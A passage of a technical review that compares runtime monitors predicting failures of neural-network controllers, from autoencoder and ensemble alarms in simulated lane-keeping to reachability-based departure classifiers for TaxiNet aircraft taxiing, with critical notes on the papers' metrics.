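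The team then added a day and night cycle to the simulator, along with rain, snow and fog of adjustable intensity. Rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 drops per second. The light and weather varied on a 60-second loop, so the car drove the same stretch of road in many conditions. Each network drove two laps of each track in eight settings: normal conditions, each of the four changes alone, and the day and night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. The team ran 72 simulations in total.

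Stocco and Calzana defined a misbehaviour as a collision or a departure from the road, because a single steering angle cannot clearly be judged right or wrong. The simulator recorded any contact with something other than the road and then put the car back on the track, so one drive could contain many failures.

Whether an alarm counted depended on its timing. The images before and after each failure fell into three periods:

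1. 30 frames, about 3 seconds, in which the monitor had to raise the alarm;
2. 50 frames, more than 4 seconds, left free for a fallback to act before the failure;
3. 60 frames after the failure, which the test ignored while the car recovered.

An alarm 3 seconds before a crash therefore counted as a miss. At 30 mph, the car covers more than 50 m in the second period. The simulations produced 765 failures, but the main results include only 526, presumably because the others came too soon after an earlier failure to leave a clean window.

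### Which autoencoder worked

The test compared four autoencoders, a recurrent network that predicts the current image from the preceding ones, and the input check from an earlier system, DeepRoad. The table gives the results pooled over the three driving networks, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. The *AUC-PRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of alarms followed by a failure) against recall (the share of failures that the monitor predicts). A monitor that raised alarms at random would score about 0.03 to 0.06 on these data.

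| Method | AUC-PRC | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.320 | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.312 | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 0.301 | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Recurrent predictor | 0.329 | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
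| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.255 | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad's input check | 0.159 | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The recurrent predictor has the best AUC-PRC but predicted only 10% of the failures. Its score ranked the windows well, but the fitted threshold was far too high. It raised no false alarms in 23,728 normal windows, so there was plenty of room to lower the threshold. Anyone choosing between scores should compare them at the same measured false alarm rate, because the same target for the gamma fit can produce very different thresholds.

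The simple autoencoder did nearly as well as the variational one. With the target at 1%, it did slightly better, predicting 60% of the failures against 56%. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% prediction rate with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the results table gives 4.6% at that setting.)

Despite an AUROC of 0.92, false alarms outnumbered correct ones because failures were rare. In the changed conditions, the variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, a precision of 28%. The false alarms came from weather or darkness too mild to cause a crash. The test used only the three training tracks, so it doesn't show how the monitor would respond to a harmless road it had never seen.

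The 11.9% leaves out repeated false alarms that came straight after a first one, because Stocco and Calzana reasoned that the first would already have started the fallback. The variational autoencoder's rate is therefore calculated over 8,649 harmless windows, compared with 16,075 for the convolutional autoencoder on the same drives. The share of driving time spent under a false alarm must have been higher than 11.9%. If every missing window was a repeat, it would be about half, although that is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.92.

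Of the three driving networks, Chauffeur handled the changed conditions best, with 121 of the 526 failures, against 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. SelfOracle predicted 81% of Chauffeur's failures, a slightly higher share than for the other networks, but its precision was only 20%, compared with 32% or 33% for the others. SelfOracle's autoencoder has no access to the steering network, so it gives a rainy road the same score whether the network handles rain well or badly. As engineers improve the network, more of the monitor's alarms become unnecessary.

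### Six seconds ahead

Stocco and Calzana repeated the calculation with longer and shorter reaction periods. The AUC-PRC fell only slightly as the period grew and stayed well above DeepRoad's even at 60 frames, about 6 seconds before the failure.

They warn against reading too much into this. The injected conditions changed smoothly, and the drives contained a fairly high level of anomaly most of the time. Six seconds is a tenth of the 60-second loop, so the rain that led to a crash was already almost as heavy 6 seconds earlier. The score was probably responding to weather in which a crash was likely, whether or not one was about to happen.

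That is still useful for a fallback, since a car that slows down when the rain gets heavy will avoid many crashes. But the result does not carry over to sudden faults, such as a shadow that confuses the network as the vehicle rounds a bend, because the monitor cannot detect the shadow before it enters the picture.

### The comparison with DeepRoad

DeepRoad's check uses VGG19, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs, to extract style and content features from each driving image. The check then compresses these features to three numbers and measures their distance to those of the training images. The variational autoencoder predicted more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad at a similar false alarm rate, and its AUC-PRC was twice as high.

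DeepRoad's original code was not available, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. They gave it 3,000 training images, five times as many as DeepRoad's developers had used, but memory limits ruled out the full training set. The comparison is fair evidence against this method but weaker evidence against feature distances in general, because VGG19 was not trained to steer and three numbers can hold very little of what it extracts.

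### Attention maps against autoencoders

ThirdEye, the attention-map monitor, clearly beat SelfOracle in its first test. Stocco and colleagues tested it on recorded drives of DAVE-2 in three groups:

- 21 laps in severe conditions from the SelfOracle study, with a dark or stormy sky;
- 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities but normal light;
- 20 laps in sunshine by deliberately damaged copies of DAVE-2.

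The damaged copies came from DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common development mistakes, such as wrongly labelled training data or a poor learning rate. Stocco and colleagues discarded copies that failed from the start. The rest caused two thirds of the 349 failures in the test.

The monitor had to raise an alarm in a one-second window ending up to 3 seconds before the failure, much later than SelfOracle's original test allowed. An earlier study in the same simulator had found 3 seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. The main measure was the *F3 score*, which combines precision P and recall R and favours recall heavily:

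F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

With its best settings, ThirdEye reached an F3 of 85 and a recall of 99%, while SelfOracle reached 57 and 86%. The largest gap in recall was on the damaged networks, where ThirdEye predicted 100% of the failures and SelfOracle 74%. In one example, a damaged DAVE-2 missed a right-hand bend on a sunny track and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before. SelfOracle's score rose only once the car was off the road and the camera no longer showed the track.

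The F3 gap between ThirdEye and SelfOracle is probably overstated. For the severe conditions, SelfOracle's reported F3 is 33, but its reported precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of 68. The same F3 values also appear for a second SelfOracle configuration with different precision and recall, which suggests a copying mistake. With 68 in place of 33, SelfOracle's average rises from 57 to 69, and ThirdEye's lead shrinks from 28 points to 16.

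How the scores in a time window were combined mattered almost as much as the choice of monitor. The original SelfOracle study averaged them, while ThirdEye's best settings used the highest. When Stocco and colleagues switched SelfOracle to the highest score, its recall rose from 61% to 86%. A single strange frame can be the only sign of trouble in a one-second window, and averaging dilutes its score.

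### Ensembles against both

Two years later, Grewal and colleagues repeated the comparison on 265 failures from the same three groups of drives, adding ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The groups came from computers that ran the simulator at different frame rates, so a fixed window of 15 frames covered different lengths of time. To correct for this, they calculated each drive's actual frame rate. They also tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the best one, whereas the ThirdEye study had used a 5% false alarm target throughout.

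The table gives the F3 scores, averaged over windows 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the failure, with overall precision and recall.

| Monitor | Severe conditions | Milder weather | Damaged networks | Average F3 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37% | 92% |
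| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24% | 88% |

SelfOracle now beats ThirdEye on average, reversing their 2022 order, and the ensembles beat both. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change in the two older monitors' scores to the new windows. The thresholds probably contributed too, because SelfOracle's best result came with a 1% false alarm target and ThirdEye's with 5%.

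ThirdEye kept its advantage over SelfOracle on the damaged networks, the task it was designed for. SelfOracle is still the better of the two for severe weather, where it also beat the ensemble of five, by 92 to 87. The paper's claim that ensembles win under all conditions therefore holds only for the ensemble of 50.

The lower F3 scores make the monitors look better than they are. If one window in five came before a failure, an alarm that never switched off would have a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F3 of 71. In severe conditions, ThirdEye and the dropout method have F3 scores of 66 and 71, with precisions of 19% and 22%. The paper doesn't give the true share of windows that come before a failure, so these two results can't be distinguished from those of a permanent alarm.

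The monitors also differed in how early they gave a warning:

| Monitor | F3, 1 second before | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 75 | 61 |
| ThirdEye | 69 | 66 | 62 |

SelfOracle loses 28 points between 1 and 3 seconds, although its original test found little loss up to 6 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the damaged networks, on which SelfOracle's F3 falls from 81 to 41. In severe weather it falls only from 96 to 86. On a sunny road, a damaged network gives an autoencoder nothing unusual to detect until the car is out of position, shortly before it leaves the road.

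The ensembles succeeded on the damaged networks by measuring disagreement among sound ones. Grewal and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 for their ensembles, kept only the copies that could drive several clean laps, and used them to score the recorded drives. A high score meant that these sound networks disagreed about how to steer, given images recorded while a different, damaged network was driving. This is useful, but it does not measure the damaged network's own uncertainty. If engineers unknowingly mislabelled their training data, every member of the ensemble would be trained on the same wrong labels, and the members might then agree on the wrong steering angle.

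The false alarm figures also rest on little driving. The thresholds came from one sunny lap per group of drives, and the paper describes no separate sunny laps for counting false alarms. Checking a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in 1,000 windows takes far more normal driving than three laps.

Even so, the advantage of ensembles is large and appears in all three groups, and Grewal and colleagues found that it held at every threshold they tried. An engineer who has the training images and enough memory should start with a small ensemble. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds on earlier work that includes SelfOracle and ThirdEye and, judging by its title, uses forecasts to choose what to test. False alarms matter less for that purpose, since they waste simulation time but don't stop a car.

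### Acting on the alarm

DeepGuard, from Hussain and colleagues, connects the autoencoder's alarm to the car's controls. It uses the same simulator, tracks and three steering networks as SelfOracle. The response depends on the size of the reconstruction error:

| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.055 | wait for the anomaly to pass |
| 0.055 to 0.059 | lane departure warning to the human driver |
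| 0.059 to 0.069 | reduce speed as well |
| above 0.069 | emergency brake, then hand control to the human driver |

The last step prevents the network from driving off again as soon as the car has stopped. Hussain and colleagues chose the levels from their simulations, in which most collisions happened at errors above 0.069. DeepGuard's responses assume that a higher score means more danger, so its score must rank conditions correctly, whereas a monitor with a single fallback needs only one good threshold.

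The levels are close together. On normal frames, SelfOracle's error had a mean of 0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.010. If DeepGuard's errors followed the same distribution, about one normal frame in 200 would exceed 0.069, or one every 17 seconds at 12 frames per second. DeepGuard smooths the errors over time, which would remove isolated high errors.

Hussain and colleagues report that the safety responses prevented between 86% and 91% of the predicted failures, depending on the network and the type of autoencoder. The failures that the monitor did not predict still happened, so the share of all failures prevented is lower. The last column below gives this share for the variational autoencoder, calculated by multiplying the percentage of failures predicted by the percentage of those prevented.

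| Steering network | Failures predicted | Predicted failures prevented | All failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| DAVE-2 | 83% | 88% | 73% |
| Epoch | 80% | 89% | 71% |

Preventing roughly three quarters or more of crashes is a real gain, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from good timing, since a car that brakes at every sign of bad weather will also have few crashes. With the variational autoencoder, a failure followed only 26% to 40% of the alarms. Hussain and colleagues don't report how often the car slowed or stopped unnecessarily, or how much longer a lap took. They also don't describe a simulated driver who could respond to the warnings. The Stanford taxiing researchers checked whether each stopped aircraft would have left the runway without the fallback, but DeepGuard's evaluation has no such check.

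Hussain and colleagues claim that DeepGuard predicts failures better than SelfOracle, at 93% against 77%, but the 93% is for Chauffeur alone and the 77% is an average over three networks. On Chauffeur, SelfOracle reached 81%. The SelfOracle and DeepRoad figures are identical to those in SelfOracle's own paper, so Hussain and colleagues apparently copied them instead of running those monitors on their new drives. DeepGuard's test also had no fixed reaction period, so it may have counted alarms that SelfOracle's test would have rejected as too late. The AUC-PRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is almost the same for the two monitors on DAVE-2 (0.356 and 0.354) and Chauffeur (0.245 and 0.242). They differ more on Epoch, where DeepGuard scored 0.425 and SelfOracle 0.391.

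They also write that SelfOracle's "healing system" acts only after a failure, but SelfOracle has no such system. Its healing period is the series of frames that the test ignores after each crash, and its paper lists automatic recovery as future work.

Physical tests are rarer than simulated ones. Pomerleau's ALVINN vehicle slowed down on real roads when its reconstruction error rose. Richter and Roy also used a real robot, which falls back to a cautious behaviour that keeps it moving. False alarms therefore slow the robot, but never below the speed of that behaviour. The network drives 50% faster than the cautious behaviour, so it covers the same distance in two thirds of the time. If half of a route looks familiar, the robot completes the whole route about 20% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. If 90% looks familiar, the gain is about 43%.

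The cautious stretches also provide training images of the new places, so the network can use its full speed there later.

### Applying the results to taxiing

The lane-keeping tests measured crashes and departures from the road, but not the steering error on each frame. A taxiing test can record both the perception error and the outcome, so a tester can find out whether the monitor missed a departure because its score was poor or because the error was too small to trigger an alarm.

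Precision and recall from the car tests will not carry over directly to aircraft taxiing, because roads have bends. At 30 mph, a car that fails to turn into a bend with a radius of 100 m is 2 m off course within 1.5 seconds. An aircraft going straight at 5 m/s, pointed 1 degree away from the runway centerline, takes over a minute to drift 6 m. The same monitor would have much longer to react on the runway, but a tester who counted only departures within a few seconds would mark many correct alarms as false.

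The ranking of the methods is more likely to hold. Boeing's TaxiNet failed on bright afternoons and at a runway crossing, so the drives with damaged networks are the closest match to its known problems. SelfOracle was weakest on those drives, and an ensemble of five did much better. To catch TaxiNet's failures, the ensemble members would still have to disagree about the shadow or the crossing, and only a test on TaxiNet can show whether they do.

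Cars and aircraft also need different warning times. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops within v²/2a, a distance it would have covered in v/2a seconds without braking. If it keeps to the same path while braking, the alarm has to come at least v/2a seconds before the departure. This is 1.3 seconds for a car at 30 mph that brakes at 5 m/s², and 2.5 seconds for an aircraft at 5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s². If the aircraft's camera takes one image per second, that can add up to another second. An alarm 3 seconds ahead, the earliest measured in the ThirdEye and ensemble tests, could therefore come too late for the aircraft.

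## Comparing alarms with actual runway departures

Some of the stops in the Stanford taxiing test were unnecessary, because the perception error was outside its tolerance but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. An error within the tolerance can also take the aircraft off the runway. To find out how well alarms match departures, a tester has to know the outcome from every position and heading, and a few hundred test runs reach only some of them.

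In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the states from which an aircraft guided by a version of TaxiNet leaves the runway in X-Plane. They then checked whether alarms based on perception error or ensemble disagreement covered those states. Their 2024 extension, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, added SCOD to the comparison.

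### Mapping the states that lead off the runway

A state consists of the aircraft's cross-track error p, its heading error θ and its distance along the runway. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of starting states from which the aircraft, steered by the network, gets 10 m or more from the centerline within a time limit. The limit was 8 seconds in the conference paper and 10 seconds in the extension.

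The calculation starts from the distance left to the edge, l = 10 − |p|. The value V of a state is the smallest l on the aircraft's path from that state onwards:

V(state) = min( l(state), V(next state) )

The tube contains every state where V is zero or less. Suppose the aircraft passes through points 6, 8, 9.5 and 10.2 m from the line. The values of l are 4, 2, 0.5 and −0.2, so V is −0.2 at all four points, and all four belong to the tube. Computing V backwards from the last point takes one comparison per step.

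The next state depends on the steering, which depends on the camera image, and there is no formula for that image. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore sampled 101 values each of p (up to 11 m either side), θ (up to 28 degrees either side) and distance along the runway (100 to 250 m). X-Plane rendered the image for each of the roughly one million combinations, TaxiNet and the controller turned each image into a turn rate, and a standard numerical solver computed V. This took about 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating a separate run from every state would have taken 67.5 days, because each run needs new images throughout.

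Some states would be in the tube even if the network's estimates were perfect. For example, an aircraft 9 m from the line and pointing 28 degrees outwards would still cross the edge in about half a second. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore also computed a tube for perfect estimates, so that comparing the two shows which states the network's errors add.

Weather and time of day add two more dimensions, and the computation a grid requires grows quickly with each one. The 2024 extension therefore uses DeepReach, a method that trains a neural network to satisfy the equation for V instead of solving it point by point. This took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The researchers trained a separate model for each of five runways because training one model for all five was unstable.

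The time limit leaves out slow departures. An aircraft at 5 m/s has to average 1 m/s sideways to leave the runway from the centerline within 10 seconds, which means pointing about 11.5 degrees off the line. A state near the centerline would therefore count as safe even if a frozen network output let the aircraft drift off the runway over a minute.

### Large errors that do no harm, and small ones that do

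For the comparison, the researchers drew maps with p on one axis and θ on the other, each for one place on the runway. They shaded the tube and, over it, the states where TaxiNet's error exceeded a threshold. The two areas differed in both directions. From some states with large errors, the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway. From others with small errors, it left. Changing the threshold from 0.45 to 0.3 or 0.6 did not remove the mismatch. (They give no unit for these thresholds.)

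Both cases can arise under the Stanford control law. Suppose the aircraft is 2 m from the centerline and pointing straight ahead, and the network outputs 6 m. The 4 m error makes the aircraft steer harder toward the centerline. Even if the estimate stayed 4 m too high, the aircraft would cross the line and settle 4 m on the other side, well inside the runway.

Now suppose the aircraft is 8 m from the line and pointing 25 degrees towards the edge. With correct estimates, it gets as far as about 9.95 m before it turns back. If the position estimate is just 1 m too low, it goes past 10 m. (These figures come from stepping the taxiing equations forward in time.)

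An error also describes only one image, but whether the aircraft leaves the runway depends on every image that follows. An aircraft can start with a good estimate and still leave the runway if it then moves to a part where the estimates are bad.

This makes the maps show more misses for error-based alarms than a closed-loop test would. If the error is small at the starting state, the map shows a miss, even if the error passes the threshold two seconds later, while the aircraft still has room to stop. A fairer test would follow each path from the tube and record whether an alarm sounds while the fallback can still keep the aircraft on the runway.

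How much small errors matter also depends on the controller. TaxiNet's proportional controller doesn't change its behavior near the edge, so an error of 1 m there can decide whether the aircraft leaves the runway. The Stanford stopping planner keeps the aircraft far enough from the edge to absorb errors up to its tolerance. Errors within that tolerance shouldn't cause a departure, so an alarm based on error would be unnecessary at times but not too lenient. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes a similar approach to computing reachable sets. It treats perception error as an outside disturbance to the closed loop instead of sampling the errors of one network.

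The mismatch is only partial. In the 2022 study, Chakraborty and Bansal found that the map of TaxiNet's errors closely resembled the tube, since both were largest near the runway edges with the aircraft pointing outwards. The resemblance is partly due to geometry, because an aircraft in that position is close to leaving the runway whatever the network outputs.

### Ensemble and SCOD alarms on the same maps

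The researchers trained an ensemble of five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights and marked the states where the variance of their estimates passed a threshold. In one corner of the map, where the aircraft is near the left edge and pointing outwards, the five networks agreed on wrong estimates, so the ensemble raised no alarm. Near the middle of the map, the networks disagreed at states where the aircraft was safe.

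This result is worse than the one ensembles had in the lane-keeping tests of Grewal and colleagues, but those tests measured whether the score was high in the seconds before a crash. The taxiing maps show single images at two thresholds, 0.25 and 0.32, and the researchers note that the result depended heavily on the threshold.

SCOD scores an image by how much its weight gradients differ from those of the training images. Its scores followed the tube more closely than the error or the ensemble did, but they still failed to mark departures properly, mainly in the left half of the map. The network does better on that side because the camera is on the right wing and has a wider view of the runway from the left.

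These rankings come from comparing maps by eye, at three thresholds for SCOD and three for the error. The extension gives no miss rate, false alarm rate or AUROC for any of the three methods, although the researchers had the data to calculate them. They also did not set the methods to the same false alarm rate, so different thresholds might narrow the gaps or change the order. They did not test an autoencoder. The maps are good evidence that each method marks some wrong states, but they reveal little about how often it does.

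### The marking that disappears at night

One of the failures on the maps would be particularly hard to detect with a novelty score. At 110 m along the runway at Grant County, the morning tube is unusually large for an aircraft that starts on the right and points towards the right-hand edge. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and saw from the images that the network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline. It steered the aircraft towards the marking and off the edge. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally.

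At 9 pm, the aircraft started from the same state but stayed on the runway because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. To check this explanation, the researchers pasted the marking from the morning image into the night image at different strengths. The position error was smaller when the marking was darker.

Farther along, at 190 m, darkness had the opposite effect. From one state near the left edge, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night, when the centerline was barely visible.

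A score that rose with darkness would be right at 190 m but wrong at 110 m, where it would stop the aircraft on the safe night run. It would probably also stay low in the morning, when the marking was about to lead the aircraft off the runway, if the training images included that stretch in daylight.

The tubes for clear and overcast mornings were very similar because this version of TaxiNet shrinks each image by averaging before using it, which removes most of the difference. A monitor that scored the full-size image could raise alarms under cloud that are irrelevant to safety. The aircraft's evening shadow also had little effect on this network, although it caused many of the failures of Boeing's TaxiNet.

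Such cases are also hard to find by ordinary testing. When Chakraborty and Bansal started runs from random states, they needed an average of 145 simulations to find one failure caused by the marking.

### A classifier trained on departures

The tube already separates safe states from unsafe ones, so it can be used to label images without human work. Gupta and colleagues used it to train a classifier that takes one camera image and outputs the probability that the aircraft will leave the runway. They took EfficientNet-B0, a standard image network, and trained it further on 240,000 labelled images from three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

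They tested it at 5 pm, a time missing from the training images, on the same three runways and on two new ones at Newark and San Francisco. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, counted over images from unsafe states, and *accuracy* is the share of all images the classifier labels correctly. The table gives the results from the 2024 extension, averaged over clear and overcast skies. "Calibrated" means a conformal method set the threshold, aiming for a recall of 99.5%.

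| Runway | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) | Recall, calibrated (%) | Accuracy, calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 97.7 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 92.7 |
| Atlanta | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Eielson, Alaska | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Newark (new) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 90.1 |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.6 | 83.5 | 99.9 | 71.2 |
| Mean | 98.0 | 94.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 |

The conference version had a lower mean recall, about 93.5%, and a slightly higher accuracy, about 96%.

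The classifier also picked up some of the patterns the researchers had earlier found by hand. It flagged images taken close to the runway's edge and images with misleading markings. On some runways, it flagged a daytime image but passed a similar one taken at night, when centerline lights help TaxiNet.

Calibration lowered the alarm threshold to a 1.9% predicted probability of failure, which led to many false alarms at San Francisco. Under overcast skies there, recall was 99.9% and accuracy was 70.1%, so nearly all the errors were false alarms, and the classifier flagged at least 30% of the safe images. If a quarter of the images were unsafe, that share would be about 40%.

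Mean recall also fell short of the 99.5% target. The 40,000 calibration images included none taken in the evening or on either of the new runways, so the conformal guarantee did not cover this test. When the researchers recalibrated with images from the test conditions, mean recall reached 99.5%, but mean accuracy dropped to 87.3%. Recalibrating for a real airport would first require working out which of its images lead to a departure.

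Even where it holds, this guarantee covers images spread evenly over positions and headings, whereas an aircraft in service spends most of its time near the centerline. Many of the unsafe test images come from near the edge, where the danger is easy to recognise, so rare failures have little effect on the average. If one random start in 145 fails because of a marking and a quarter of all states are unsafe, marking failures make up less than 3% of the unsafe states. A classifier could miss most of them and still reach 98% recall. Reporting recall separately for marking failures would be much more informative.

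### Slowing down after the alarm

As a fallback, the aircraft cuts its speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image and returns to normal control when an image passes. With the classifier and this fallback running, the tube for one Grant County case shrank from 25.75% of states to 14.83%. In the conference version it shrank only to 18.24%. The system ran at 25 images per second, compared with 33 without the monitor.

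The percentages are shares of the map, not of taxi runs, so they don't translate into 42% fewer departures in service. They may also understate the gain. The conference grid extends 11 m from the centerline and the runway ends at 10 m, so 9% of the grid's states are already off the runway. If the percentages include those states, the fallback removed about two thirds of the preventable failures.

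However, the slowing is very gentle. At 25 images per second, the deceleration is 0.25 m/s², so a continuous alarm would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop the aircraft. If the aircraft kept pointing 10 degrees off the line, it would move 8.7 m sideways in that distance.

The benefit also depends on the steering model. In the Stanford equations, the turn rate is proportional to speed, so a slower aircraft follows the same curve over the ground and reaches the edge later, unless it stops first. The model in the extension sets the turn rate independently of speed, so a slower aircraft can turn back in a shorter distance. If the researchers kept the 10-second limit, some of the departures that dropped out of the tube may have happened after the limit. Repeating the experiment with speed-dependent steering and a longer limit would show how much of the 42% remains.

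*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), which is about robots that avoid failures predicted from camera images, defines the unsafe set as the states from which failure follows whatever the controller does. On a runway, that set lies inside TaxiNet's tube. An alarm is useful only in the rest of the tube, where a fallback could still prevent failure. Neither taxiing paper reports the classifier's recall for that part alone.

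The researchers also tried a fallback that steers by GPS, which they simulated by adding random noise to the true position and heading. This fallback shrank the tube considerably, but an aircraft with such a signal could monitor its position directly, as Collins did.

### Where the classifier fails

The classifier's mistakes cluster at the boundary of the tube, where two images can look almost the same even though the aircraft leaves the runway after one and not the other. The classifier can't always tell them apart from a single image, so Gupta and colleagues suggest using the preceding images too.

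Failures of a kind that did not occur on the training runways are a more serious problem. On one test runway, yellow lines mislead TaxiNet, and the classifier often missed the resulting failures because no training runway had yellow lines.

The labels also apply to only one network, controller and speed. If engineers retrain TaxiNet, the tube changes, so they have to recompute it and retrain the classifier. When the researchers retrained TaxiNet on images from its own tube, the tube shrank by 20%, but some previously safe states became unsafe. The old classifier would have raised alarms at states the new network handled and missed some of the new network's failures at the newly unsafe states.

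Finally, the test labels come from the same simulator and approximate method as the training labels, so any mistake in the tube affects both and can't be detected from the table.

### Monitors that use the weather instead of the image

The VerifAI group at Berkeley also learned a monitor from simulated failures, but theirs doesn't use camera images. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) ran 500 simulations of TaxiNet in X-Plane with varying weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there. They labelled the conditions at each moment of a run as safe if the aircraft met this requirement in at least eight of the ten time steps starting five steps later. The delay gives the monitor time to act. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict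 the label.

The tree's inputs must be things the aircraft can know reliably without the camera, such as the time and the weather report. Given the time, weather and starting state, the tree raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm under clear skies, when the aircraft's shadow confuses the network. Alarms were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there are no shadows. The tree reproduced the pattern that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand.

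With this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the markers 1,000 feet from the start, where a long patch of black skid marks covers the centerline. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the inputs and gave the tree the last ten time steps instead of one. The new monitor switched to the safe controller after ten steps over skid marks and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft was past them. The single tire mark that Fremont and colleagues painted had made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the failures depend on the length of the patch.

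An engineer can read why a tree like this raised an alarm. The tree can also raise an alarm before the image looks unusual. But someone has to think of every relevant condition beforehand, and the skid marks show how easily one can be left out. The tree can't respond to a dirty lens, for example, unless dirt is an input.

Torfah and colleagues adjusted the training to prefer false alarms to misses, but they reported neither rate, and their evidence consists of example runs. The safe controller was a stand-in that imitated a human pilot. Five hundred simulations is a small sample, since they calculate that even a coarse division of the five conditions gives 6,144 combinations. The tree therefore has to extrapolate to most of them.

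Later work from the same line of research has moved away from taxiing. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) describes a monitor that predicts when a system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and uses counterexamples to improve it. Its case study is a driving system. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn monitors for systems with several machine-learned controllers.

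### Scores that need no failures

The departure classifier needs a simulator that reproduces the failures, a tube for each runway and new labels whenever the network changes. A novelty score needs only normal images. It may be the only way to raise an alarm for a failure nobody has simulated, such as the one with the yellow lines, provided the lines raise the image's score enough. The two could run together, with the classifier detecting known failures and the novelty score flagging images unlike the classifier's training set. Neither taxiing paper tests this combination.

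Recent work on robot arms gives numbers for this comparison, which the taxiing maps do not. The robots use *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested how well five novelty scores identified the failures of a model that succeeded in 40.3% of attempts. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, which is 0.5 for guessing. The scores reached between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. Novelty was therefore weakly related to failure, as on the runway.

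*ReAP* (2026) compares monitors on three tasks with real robots. SAFE, a monitor trained on recorded failures, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.75, only slightly above the novelty scores RND (0.69) and LogpZO (0.73). The paper's own monitor, which recognises failures in progress and also predicts the result of the next action, averaged 0.80.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reports a monitor that uses the model's internal activations, needs no failure labels and is competitive with SAFE. Its AUROC was 0.909 for distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones, but 0.788 for distinguishing failed moments from successful ones. A taxiing monitor has to do the second, harder task because it must raise the alarm at the right moment.

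*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues for such monitors on the practical ground that nobody can list every way a robot might fail. It found that scores computed from an already trained robot controller classified most attempts as successes, including many failures, while scores trained for failure detection separated the two much better. SCOD and the ensemble on the taxiing maps were general-purpose scores, so a score designed for the runway might do better than either.
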